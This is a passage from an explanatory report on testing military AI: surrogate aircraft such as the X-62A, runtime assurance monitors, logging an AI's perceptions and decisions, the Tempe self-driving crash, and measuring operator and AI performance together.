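Suppose the planner approaches the boundary 200 times and the monitor intervenes in 30 of them. The aircraft never crosses the boundary, but that 0% failure rate is for the planner and monitor together. Counting all 30 interventions as planner failures would give a rate of 15%, which is too high. Testers can load the 30 situations into a simulator and let each one continue without the monitor. If the planner turns away in time in 24 and crosses the boundary in six, the best estimate of its own failure rate is six in 200, or 3%.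 The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the simulator reproduces those last few seconds.

Testers can also observe the missing behaviour in flight if the limit is artificial. They can declare a "floor" thousands of metres above the ground and set the monitor to record when it would have intervened, but not to take control. The AI then completes its manoeuvre, and the safety pilot still has plenty of height to recover.

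### The X-62A VISTA

The best-known surrogate is the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. For AI tests, a Lockheed Martin module passes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to the software under test and translates the software's commands for the flight controls.

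*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes safety arrangements for a proposed test of this type, in which a neural network flies one of two aircraft in formation. The test team would fly only in daylight, plan every scenario in advance and try each one in simulation first. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. The test would not include a simulated enemy.

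AI agents piloted 12 flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), two programmes shared these flights. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme practised dogfighting (combat within visual range) against simulated aircraft.

In September 2023, Air Combat Evolution's agents flew the X-62A against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The official account from Edwards Air Force Base calls this the first such engagement between AI and a human. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the school's deputy commandant says the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour". Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports this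 figure as the speed of the jets, but it is more plausibly their closing speed. At that rate they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

Edwards reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines a flight. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already airborne. DARPA also swapped agents from different contractors, including EpiSci and PhysicsAI. A surrogate aircraft is meant to allow such rapid changes, but they also mean the 21 flights did not all test the same product.

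Two pilots on board monitored the aircraft and switched between agents, and both Defense News and Aerospace America report that they never had to take over from the AI. The school's commandant said the agents "performed well in general". Aerospace America notes that the Air Force and DARPA did not disclose how often the agents won, so no official figure supports claims that the AI beat the human pilot or lost to him. The flights are evidence that, under close supervision, a test team could let changing AI software fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, but they don't establish how good the AI was at combat.

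The X-62A tests left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. An agent that manoeuvres well when it is given its opponent's position may do badly when it has to rely on an intermittent radar track.

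Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, on five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet, although it bobbed up and down near these limits as the share of control shifted between pilot and backup. When the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had limited the command correctly, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model predicted.

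The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. The small overshoots still matter because the mathematical proof applies to a model of the aircraft and doesn't guarantee how the real one will behave. These flights also didn't test the system on an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related safety system to a neural network trained to fly by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

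### VENOM and the uncrewed aircraft

Because there is only one X-62A, the Air Force and DARPA have fitted a group of ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets AI fly them, under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), a military news release, describes months of ground tests, and simulation going back to 2024. The modified aircraft began flying in June 2026, at first to check that they were safe with the new equipment. An AI agent first controlled one in July.

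A VENOM pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. According to DARPA (2026), the kit automates both the flight controls and the sensors without changing the jet's core software. This could fill one of the gaps in the X-62A tests. DARPA plans to use the aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which covers combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. By September 2026, mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

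An uncrewed surrogate is closer to the aircraft that will eventually carry the AI, but it cannot carry a safety pilot. In July 2023, AFRL flew machine-learning agents on a three-hour sortie of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet made by Kratos. AFRL had first tested the agents in simulation, on the X-62A, and with XQ-58A hardware on the ground, so each step changed only part of the system.

The Air Force is now testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports a goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. There are two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, and their tests in 2026 progressed in stages:

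| Date in 2026 | Test |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the year | Vengeance carries inert weapons, to check its handling and its response to operators |
| July | Fury fires a weapon at a simulated target |
| October | An F-22 pilot gives high-level orders to a Fury, whose software carries them out |
| November | Vengeance launches an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target |

The entries for July and October come from Stassis, and Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) describes the two Vengeance tests. Firing at a digital target tests the weapon's release and the chain of commands behind it, but cannot show that the missile would hit a real aircraft or that the drone's own sensors would have found one. The Air Force had scheduled the next step, an exercise called Emerald Flag, for December.

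The Air Force buys the airframe and the software that flies the mission separately. It awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, while three other firms were still competing to supply the software, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reports that the general in charge said in late September that the choice was getting close. The software company Shield AI says its Hivemind product carried out an F-22 pilot's orders and, in a separate test, flew several of the drones in formation, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. If the Air Force picks a different supplier, now or later, evidence about the airframe's strength and handling will still apply, but testers will have to repeat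 most tests of tactical behaviour.

### When results carry over to the final platform

Results carry over to other aircraft best when the AI makes high-level decisions and a separate controller adapts them to the aircraft. Researchers using *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, trained an AI only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other fighters against an opponent that followed fixed rules. The same tactical software won 45.5% of its fights with a low-level controller tuned to each aircraft, but only 13.2% with the F-16's controller settings on every aircraft. The researchers do not claim that the AI would work on every aircraft, and the whole comparison took place in simulation, where sensors and processors cause fewer unexpected problems.

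The same question arises with ground vehicles. DARPA's RACER programme develops software for driving off-road at speed. It started with wheeled vehicles of about 2 tons that steer like a car, and later added 12-ton tracked vehicles that steer by running their tracks at different speeds. The software's ability to recognise a ditch may carry over between them if the cameras have a similar view, but its decisions about whether to cross the ditch or how early to brake cannot carry over unless it takes account of the vehicle's size and weight.

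Engineers also need to set the safety takeover point for each aircraft. In the earlier example, the surrogate took over when it was 6.1 seconds from the edge. The reconnaissance drone is slower, at 30 metres a second, but it would need 6.8 seconds if it could bank only 30 degrees and its small processor lengthened the reaction time to 1.5 seconds. With the surrogate's setting, it would cross the line by about 21 metres.

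For the drone, testers might divide the surrogate's results like this:

| What differs on the drone | What the surrogate's results still support | What testers must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Detection rates, if the camera, height and vibration match | Turns, safety boundaries and backup manoeuvres |
| Camera | How the planner responds to a given set of boxes | Detection rates, and complete flights with the new camera |
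| Processor | Decisions from the same recorded inputs, if the software gives identical outputs | Timing, dropped frames and the monitor's reaction time |
| No pilot on board | Behaviour before any takeover | Lost radio links and automatic recovery |

This division works less well when the differences interact. A slightly slower turn gives the camera a different view, which may cause the detector to miss a vehicle and the planner to choose another route. After a minute, the drone may be in a situation that the surrogate never met. Testers can catch some of these effects by replaying the surrogate's recorded inputs on the drone's processor, but those inputs don't change in response to the drone's decisions. Testers also need to fly a few matching missions on both aircraft, including some in difficult conditions, and compare the routes as well as the final scores.

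A surrogate such as the X-62A can reduce the mismatch by imitating the final aircraft's handling, but it cannot reproduce the images from a camera it does not carry. If the drone's camera sits behind the exhaust and films through shimmering hot air, flying more tests on a surrogate with its camera in the nose will not reveal the problem.

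## Recording what the AI perceived and decided

Engineers may be unable to confirm a suspected fault if they did not record the right data, as with the fixed-wing interceptor. People on the ground can film what an aircraft does, but to learn why, engineers need a record of what its software received and decided. They have to choose what to record before take-off.

### The recording chain

Onboard instrumentation records information at each step between the camera and the result. For the reconnaissance drone, with its detector and route planner, a full log would contain:

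| Step | Contents of the log |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor input | Video frames, exposure setting, the drone's position and attitude |
| Model version and settings | Versions of the detector and planner, confidence threshold |
| Detections | Position, type and confidence score of each detected object |
| Internal picture of the scene | List of tracked objects, with estimated positions and speeds |
| Options considered | Routes the planner compared, and its score for each |
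| Chosen action | Selected route and the commands to the autopilot |
| Operator input | Picture on the operator's screen, and each button press |
| Outcome | Path flown and, once somebody has checked, what was on the ground |

The log should include detections that score below the threshold and never reach the operator. If the threshold is 0.50 and the detector gave a real tank 0.48, a small adjustment may be enough, but a score of 0.02 points to a much larger problem. Engineers also need the settings, since a unit may have changed the threshold in the field. Under the Department of Defense manual, test plans should use data and model versions to identify how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed over time.

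All the entries need a common clock. Suppose the drone draws a box at 12.4 seconds past the minute, the ground station displays it at 12.7, and the operator rejects it at 13.6. If the ground station's clock is 1.5 seconds slow, it logs the rejection at 12.1, before the drone drew the box, and an investigator might conclude that the operator rejected something else. Satellite navigation signals can give both machines the same time. If the enemy jams those signals, the drone and the ground station can exchange timestamped messages and calculate the difference between their clocks.

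### One missed tank, four explanations

Suppose the drone flies past a barn with a tank parked beside it, and headquarters never hears about the tank. A score of 0.50 or more should bring the drone back for a closer picture, which the operator then judges. Any of four faults could have caused the miss, and each leaves a different log:

| Log entry | Sensor fault | Perception error | Planning error | Operator override |
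|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video frame | Glare hides the tank | Tank visible | Tank visible | Tank visible |
| Detector | No detection | Tank, score 0.31 | Tank, score 0.64 | Tank, score 0.64 |
| Planner | Keeps to its route | Keeps to its route | Visits a tractor first and runs out of time | Turns back towards the barn |
| Operator | No input | No input | No input | Cancels the turn after 0.9 seconds |
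| Possible remedy | Lens hood or exposure control | More training images | New rule for ranking detections | Training or a clearer display |

Investigators can read the log from the camera onwards to find the first wrong entry, though it may not be the only fault. Porter and colleagues suggest working backward through the processing stages, varying parts of the recorded data to find where the error arises. For the perception error, engineers could remove some haze from the frame and run the same version of the detector again. If the score rises from 0.31 to 0.70, haze contributed to the miss. They could then give the planner the box it should have received. If the planner still routes to the tractor first, a better detector alone would not have found the tank.

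An override is harder to explain from the log. An operator who cancels after 0.9 seconds may have been hasty, or headquarters may have just ordered the drone home by radio. Testers need the radio traffic or the operator's own account to tell which.

Successful flights need the same examination. According to Porter and colleagues, testers must be able to tell a good decision from a blunder that happened to work. They must also be able to tell whether a failure was a rare exception to a sound decision rule or the predictable result of a bad one. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, had already argued that watching a system perform is not enough to evaluate its decisions, especially if it will work in a team with people.

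### The Tempe crash

Investigators had a log of this kind after a test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber was developing, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

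The sensors had detected her in time. The radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). At 39 miles an hour, its speed when it hit her, the car would travel about 98 metres in that time.

The failure began in perception. The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. It therefore could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. A log of single frames would not have shown this fault, because the fault was in how the software connected one frame with the next.

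According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into its path 1.2 seconds, or about 21 metres, before impact. By then it was too late to avoid the pedestrian. Braking could still have softened the impact, but Uber's engineers had added a planning function called "action suppression" to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it delayed the braking.

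The NTSB also found that the safety operator was looking towards her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The car's data show that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The agency gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The log showed the order of events, but the investigators had to judge how much weight to give each failure. They also had to examine the system's design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

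### Systems that record themselves

A car company with a small test fleet can collect its logs by hand, but armed forces would need to collect them from many units, often with poor communications. In 2020, Porter and colleagues proposed a *built-in infrastructure for recording data*, or BIRD, for nearly all military systems that use AI or autonomy. Each system would record its own data, and a secure pipeline would collect, store and share data from exercises and missions as well as tests.

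The pipeline might start with a soldier plugging a cable into the drone after it lands. Software would check that the log was complete, attach the mission details and send it to a central store when a connection became available. A tester could then retrieve the logs of every flight over stubble that used a given version of the detector. Developers could get new training images from the same store.

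Porter and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on human observers. The military has too few testers to record the conditions and the system's response at every test point, and people describe scenes too coarsely. An observer may enter "tank beside barn, light dust" for two flights on which the images differed in thousands of pixels. If the detector finds the tank on one flight and misses it on the other, testers can't tell why from the notes.

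The minimum, in their view, is to record the inputs the system received and the behaviour that followed. Recording the intermediate steps as well helps testers locate errors, and modular software makes this easy. For example, if a detector passes a list of boxes to a separate planner, engineers can copy that list. But there may be no such list when one large network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

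The proposal also makes the number of recorded channels adjustable. Testers might record almost everything at first, when they don't yet know which channels matter, and cut back to a core set after fielding. They could switch other channels back on after an accident or a software update. The same connections could also carry data into the system, such as simulated tanks for the drone to see during training. However, they would give an attacker another way in.

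Porter and colleagues want the armed forces to write the infrastructure into each programme's formal requirements. They point to conventional software programmes that put off building a data pipeline until the system was mature, with chaotic results.

### Cognitive instrumentation in the 2025 guidebook

In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense still describes cognitive instrumentation as an "emerging solution". It recommends tools inside the system that record, during testing and operation, sensor readings, the software's representation of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. Analysts would turn these data into displays that show, for example, where the system was uncertain. Testers would also deliberately change the surroundings and see how the internal data change.

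According to the guidebook, such data can distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty hardware. If the drone's log showed that the detector placed a box on the left of the frame but the planner received it on the right, the cause might be a coding error. An inadequate algorithm might discard an object's past movement whenever its label changed, as in Tempe. Low scores for clearly visible tanks on snow, but not on grass, would suggest too few training images with snow.

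The department warns that the instruments add cost and complexity, can produce more data than analysts can handle, and may not make AI components understandable. It also says "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation of autonomous systems. Instead of dedicated tools, it refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models' outputs understandable to people. Five years after the BIRD proposal, a programme that wanted such an instrument would still have had to develop much of it.

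### How much a log explains about a neural network

The drone's detector is a neural network, a series of layers that turn the pixels into millions of intermediate numbers and finally into boxes. Engineers could record the intermediate numbers, but a single early layer might produce 64 grids of 480 by 270 numbers for each frame. At two bytes a number and 30 frames a second, that is about 500 megabytes a second, more than two and a half times as much data as the uncompressed video.

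It is usually better to save the exact input and the model version, and recalculate the internal numbers on the ground. The calculation must run exactly as it did in the air, with the same numerical precision. If the software carries information from one frame to the next, the recording must also include its stored state or start early enough to rebuild it.

Recording the values inside a neural network does not explain what they mean. Porter and colleagues note that in an opaque network nobody knows in advance which layers or nodes affect the output, or how. They also say that engineers need more research to decide what to record in systems trained by reinforcement learning.

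The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook describes several methods for testing which parts of an input influence a model's output. A *saliency map* marks the pixels where a slight change would alter the output most. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, or LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for instance with some patches greyed out, and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

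Suppose the detector gives a tank a score of 0.82. LIME attributes 0.05 of the score to the turret and 0.45 to the ground behind the tank. An engineer looks through the training images and finds fresh track marks behind nearly every tank. The detector may have learned to rely on the marks, in which case it will miss tanks on a paved road. Testers can check by parking a tank on a paved road and flying the detector over it.

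This kind of explanation is a hypothesis about one image and very similar ones. Grey patches also create images that no camera would take, and the patches themselves may affect the model's output.

Interpretability researchers have also tried to identify what a network represents internally. In one method, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's internal numbers as a short list of active "features". They then examine the inputs that activate each feature. They can also suppress a feature and see whether the output changes, which is stronger evidence of the feature's role than an association alone. If the drone's detector had a feature for track marks, engineers could log it as another channel.

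Much of this work in 2025 and 2026 has been on language models, so its value for a drone's detector is less certain. The second network also loses some of the information, and people may give a feature a name that fits only the examples they looked at. The February 2025 guidebook says that theoretical understanding of machine learning is limited and has not yet produced practical tools for characterising a model's performance envelope. For now, a good log should show testers the stage at which an error arose, but they will often need further experiments to find out why a network made it.

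### What to store and what to throw away

Uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes a pixel and 30 frames a second, takes up about 187 megabytes a second, or 1.34 terabytes in a two-hour flight. The detections would take up only 432 megabytes over the same flight, even with 50 in every frame at 40 bytes each. The drone can therefore keep every detection, and almost all of the storage problem comes from the video.

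A small solid-state drive can hold the 1.34 terabytes of video from one flight, but moving and keeping the data is harder. Sending that video over a radio link of 5 megabits a second would take about 25 days, while sending the detections would take under 12 minutes. A fleet of 100 drones, each making two flights a day, would produce nearly 270 terabytes of video daily.

Ordinary video compression might reduce the stream to 1 megabyte a second, or 7.2 gigabytes a flight. It discards details that people barely notice but the detector may react to, so a replay could produce a different score from the one in the air. Engineers could instead save the reduced images that the detector receives. At 640 by 640 pixels, this takes about 265 gigabytes a flight and allows an exact replay. These images would be of limited use, however, for testing a later detector that works on larger ones.

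The drone can also save full video only when something notable happens. This *event trigger* might be a detection just below the threshold, a rejection by the operator or an intervention by the runtime assurance monitor. To capture what led up to the event, the drone keeps the latest video in a *ring buffer*, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents. A 60-second buffer needs about 11 gigabytes. If the drone saves the 60 seconds before each trigger and the 30 seconds after it, 20 events take up 336 gigabytes, a quarter of the space the full recording needs.

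Event-triggered recording loses failures that no person or onboard system detected. If the detector gives a tank a score of 0.02, it produces no box or rejection, so nothing triggers a save and the drone overwrites the video a minute later. This is a serious gap because testers want to find such misses.

A ring buffer also loses the record of any cause older than the period it covers, such as a wrong setting ten minutes before a failure. It can even overwrite the failure itself if nobody saves the data in time. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and investigators lost the cockpit voice recording because the recorder kept running after landing and overwrote its two-hour memory.

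*Random sampling* can find unnoticed failures. The drone divides the flight into 720 ten-second clips and saves each with a probability of 1%, whatever the clip contains. This gives about seven clips, or 13 gigabytes, and over many flights the clips represent ordinary operation fairly. But sampling will probably miss a rare incident. Even if 100 similar ten-second incidents occur across the fleet, there is a 37% chance that the drones save none of them.

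The drone should therefore use both methods and label each clip with the reason for saving it, so that analysts can separate the two kinds, as they do with the results of an adaptive search.

### Weight, power and timing

According to the February 2025 guidebook, developers often install diagnostic equipment during development and remove it before fielding to save weight, power or cooling. The saving matters on a small drone, where a 300-gram recorder drawing 10 watts would use 20 watt-hours on a two-hour flight and might require another 100 grams of battery. The department still sees a case for keeping the equipment in AI systems, because each retraining changes the model's performance and engineers need diagnostic data to correct any decline. It adds that a system can store the data internally, as aircraft do, or make them available through a port, like the one mechanics use on a car, instead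 of transmitting everything.

Recording can also alter the behaviour that testers want to measure. At 30 frames a second, the detector has 33 milliseconds for each frame. If it needs 30 milliseconds and logging takes another 5 on the same processor, the detector falls behind and starts skipping frames. Removing the logger before fielding would change the timing again, so the fielded drone would differ from the one that passed the tests. Engineers can give the recorder its own processor and let it copy data without making the detector wait. Testers should then run the drone with the recorder set up as it will be in service, and recheck the drone's timing after any change to the recorded channels.

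### Capture and secrecy

The enemy may recover a drone that crashes behind the front line, along with its records of what the AI perceived and decided. Porter and colleagues warn that an adversary who can read such records could at least partly reverse-engineer the system. An adversary who can write to them could plant false data and corrupt later training or evaluation.

Encryption reduces the first danger. The drone can carry a key that can only encrypt data, while the decryption key stays at a secure base. But data in working memory remain exposed, and the enemy can examine the detector itself without any log. The drone could erase everything when it loses contact, but that would also destroy evidence that friendly troops could otherwise recover after an accident.

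To guard against false data, the drone can include in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that analysts can detect later changes. It also signs the log with a secret key, which it should hold in a tamper-resistant chip. If the enemy might have had access to the drone, analysts should keep its records out of the training data until they have checked them.

Secrecy also restricts friendly users, such as the manufacturer's engineers, who may not have clearance to see the recordings. A video of a field may be harmless alone but sensitive when combined with the time, position and target list. Testers can store these channels separately and release only some of them, such as processing times and confidence scores. They can also run the manufacturer's new detector on secret video at a government site and return the results. The engineers could learn, for example, that recall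 had fallen over snow, but they could not see the video to find out why.

### Contracts that give testers access

Porter and colleagues report that manufacturers' proprietary concerns had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers. They argue that testers need rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data the system generates.

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 makes the programme manager responsible for giving the test team the relevant datasets, trained models, metadata and associated data rights. It also tells operational test organisations to help shape contracts to secure access to the models' structure, trained parameters and training methods. Such a policy binds the programme office, but the manufacturer owes only what its contract specifies. The February 2025 guidebook stresses that the government will not get expanded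 diagnostic data unless it contracts for them.

Testers can help by estimating what missing information would cost. Suppose a manufacturer asks $1 million more for the right to inspect and rerun its detector. If testers would otherwise need 300 extra flights at $5,000 each, or $1.5 million in total, paying for the right saves $500,000. The guidebook suggests that a programme might invite bids with different levels of data sharing, which would give the government a price to compare with the cost of extra testing. The government can do this only before it has chosen a supplier.

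Partial access may sometimes be enough. If the manufacturer gives testers a sealed copy of the detector to run on their own images, the testers can replay recorded flights and use LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs. They still cannot inspect the internal layers or find out whether the training data included any images of snow.

The same questions arise when armed forces buy commercial AI. Mondaq's law-firm overview *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* advises companies to establish where a service processes and stores its logs, and whether they may use customer data to improve their models. It also describes a rule proposed by the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing contracts. The rule could give the government broad ownership of custom modifications. Suppliers may resist such terms or charge more for them. Owning a modification would also do little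 to help a tester who cannot get the log from the supplier's server.

### Flight recorders as a precedent

Airliners have long carried recorders despite their weight and cost. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as height, speed and control movements in a crash-resistant case. Investigators can compare these with the cockpit voice recording and the wreckage.

Flight data is easier to record than what an AI perceived and decided. One common flight-recorder format stores 1,024 12-bit numbers per second, so 25 hours of flight take up about 138 megabytes, less than one second of the drone's uncompressed video. A recorded height of 3,000 metres also means the same thing after a software update, whereas an internal value in a neural network may mean something else after retraining. An AI recorder therefore has to store the model version, and preferably a copy of the model, with the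 data.

Airlines and air forces also use recorded data from flights on which nothing went wrong. In the US Air Force's Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance programme, analysts search data from routine flights for warning signs, such as aircraft that repeatedly approach a runway too fast, so that the service can change its training or procedures before an accident. The BIRD proposal for AI is similar, except that analysts can define an unsafe approach speed in advance, whereas they can identify a missed tank only if somebody knows it was there.

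These programmes depend on the cooperation of crews, so they generally keep routine safety analysis separate from discipline. The drone's log records how long its operator looked at each picture and which button the operator pressed. If operators expect punishment for every wrong press, they may reject doubtful detections to protect themselves, and the recording will then have changed the behaviour in the log. Commanders still need access when a strike kills civilians or somebody has deliberately broken the rules. Before the first flight, armed forces can decide who may open the records and for what purpose, and tell the operators.

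## Measuring the operator and the AI together

Headquarters needs to know whether the reports it receives are right. This depends on both the detector and the drone's operator, so testers have to measure them together. A log may show that the operator rejected a box after 0.9 seconds, but not whether the reports are right.

### How a more accurate model can make a worse team

Consider two hypothetical versions of the detector, each with its own display. Version A classifies 95% of objects correctly, but its display gives the operator little help in finding the errors. The operator corrects 20% of them and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Version B classifies only 90% correctly, but its display enlarges each doubtful object. The operator corrects 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. For every 1,000 objects, the results are:

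| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs from the model | 950 | 900 |
| Errors the operator corrects | +10 | +70 |
| Correct outputs the operator overrides | −19 | −9 |
| Correct results from the team | 941 (94.1%) | 961 (96.1%) |

As a formula,

**team accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c**

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w is the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides.

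An AI with 95% reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90% if people struggle to make up for its errors, according to *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a session at an international meeting on military AI in Seoul. The paper adds that many programmes assume a human will fix the machine's mistakes but don't test this properly, and often ignore the possibility that the human will overrule a correct output.

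With version A, the operator makes the results slightly worse than the model's own. An operator who wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs would have to correct more than 38% of the errors to improve on the model's results. If the model were 99% accurate, the same operator would lower the team's accuracy even by correcting every error, because in 1,000 outputs there would be only 10 errors to correct and about 20 wrong overrides. The operator may still be worth keeping, because preventing one strike on a school bus could justify rejecting many real tanks. Testers should therefore report the most serious errors separately.

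The operator's behaviour also depends on the model. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review of experiments which found that people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the detector may therefore reduce the share of its remaining errors that operators catch. Operators can also trust a system too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

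An AI system that does well in a controlled test may still fail in ordinary use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report with recommendations for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The report also warns that people may perform worse with an AI system than without it. Testers therefore need to measure the operator alone, the model alone and the two together.

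### Usability, workload and situation awareness

Team accuracy shows how often the operator and detector succeed, but not why. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers also measure at least usability, workload and trust. They expect the existing tools for measuring these to need little change for AI, although where and how testers use them will depend on the operator's role.

*Usability* is how easily an operator can get a system to do what they intend. In the System Usability Scale, the operator rates five favourable and five unfavourable statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Testers convert each answer to between 0 and 4 points, with more points for a better opinion, then multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score out of 100. For example, an operator who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 produces a score of 75. The score does not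 show which part of the display caused trouble, and operators may like a simple display that hides how uncertain the detections are. Testers should therefore also time common tasks and count mistakes.

*Workload* is how much a task demands of a person relative to what that person can give. With the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, operators rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think the task went. Ratings of 80, 10, 70, 60, 50 and 30 give a simple average of 50. This score can hide short periods of overload. An operator who had nothing to do for 50 minutes and too much to do for 10 may report a moderate workload for the hour.

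Performance suffers when workload is very low as well as when it is very high, so a low workload score is not always good. Porter and colleagues note that overloaded operators drop some of their tasks, and checking the AI may be the first they drop. Operators with too little to do become bored and may be slow to intervene, as the safety operator was in the Tempe crash. Automation can also replace the work of doing a task with the work of supervising the machine. To claim that an AI reduces workload, testers need to compare the same work with and without it.

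*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask a drone operator where the last vehicle was, whether it was moving towards friendly troops, and whether the drone has enough battery to follow it. They then compare the answers with the simulator's ground truth. Stopping the simulation interrupts the task, and operators may memorise what testers tend to ask about. SAGAT may also underrate an operator who does not remember the battery level but knows where to find it on the screen. It is also hard to use on a live flight, because the aircraft keeps moving while the operator answers.

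### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an operator's belief that the system will perform when something is at stake. *Reliance* is what the operator does, such as confirming a box without checking the picture. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do under the current conditions.

Testers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. One of the most common, the Jian scale, asks people to rate 12 statements about trust and suspicion from 1 to 7. Porter and colleagues recommend asking about particular tasks and conditions, because the usual answer to whether someone trusts a system is "It depends." These invented results show why testers should measure reliance as well:

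| Conditions | Detector's boxes that are correct | Boxes operators confirm without checking | Average stated trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% | 90% | 5.8 |
| Dust | 55% | 88% | 3.1 |

The operators know that the detector is unreliable in dust, so their stated trust is fairly well calibrated. But they still confirm nearly every box, perhaps because they have no time to check. A questionnaire alone would have missed this, and some operators will also answer with what they think their commander wants to hear. Trust and reliance can also differ the other way round, when operators trust a system but check it carefully because a mistake would be so serious.

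Reliance is hard to observe in most tests because the operator has to use the equipment. According to Porter and colleagues, units in the field leave many systems behind, turn them off or ignore them, even when procedures require their use. They recommend adding less structured test events in which operators can choose whether to use the AI. Testers also have to distinguish reliance from agreement. An operator who confirms a detector's box around a tank may have spotted the tank before the box appeared. In some trials, testers can ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the box, though this makes the operator look more carefully than usual.

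The National Academies found that researchers were using a growing number of measures of trust, people's understanding of AI systems and explanation quality, but had not yet established how reliable and valid those measures were. The same score on two trust scales may therefore mean different things. A more direct way to test an operator's understanding is to ask them to predict what the AI will do next and compare the prediction with what happens.

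### Physiological signals and behavioural logs

According to the Department of Defense manual, testing will involve "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". Sensors can track gaze, pupil size, heart rate or the brain's electrical activity without interrupting the task. An eye tracker might show that an operator confirmed the AI's box around a vehicle without looking at the vehicle, which a questionnaire would not reliably reveal.

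These signals can have several causes. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and the heart beats faster with mental strain, heat or fear. A person can also look straight at a tank without noticing it. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by recording each operator at rest and during tasks of known difficulty. Helmer and colleagues say that methods such as eye tracking and self-reports need adapting for the continuing measurement that systems already in use require.

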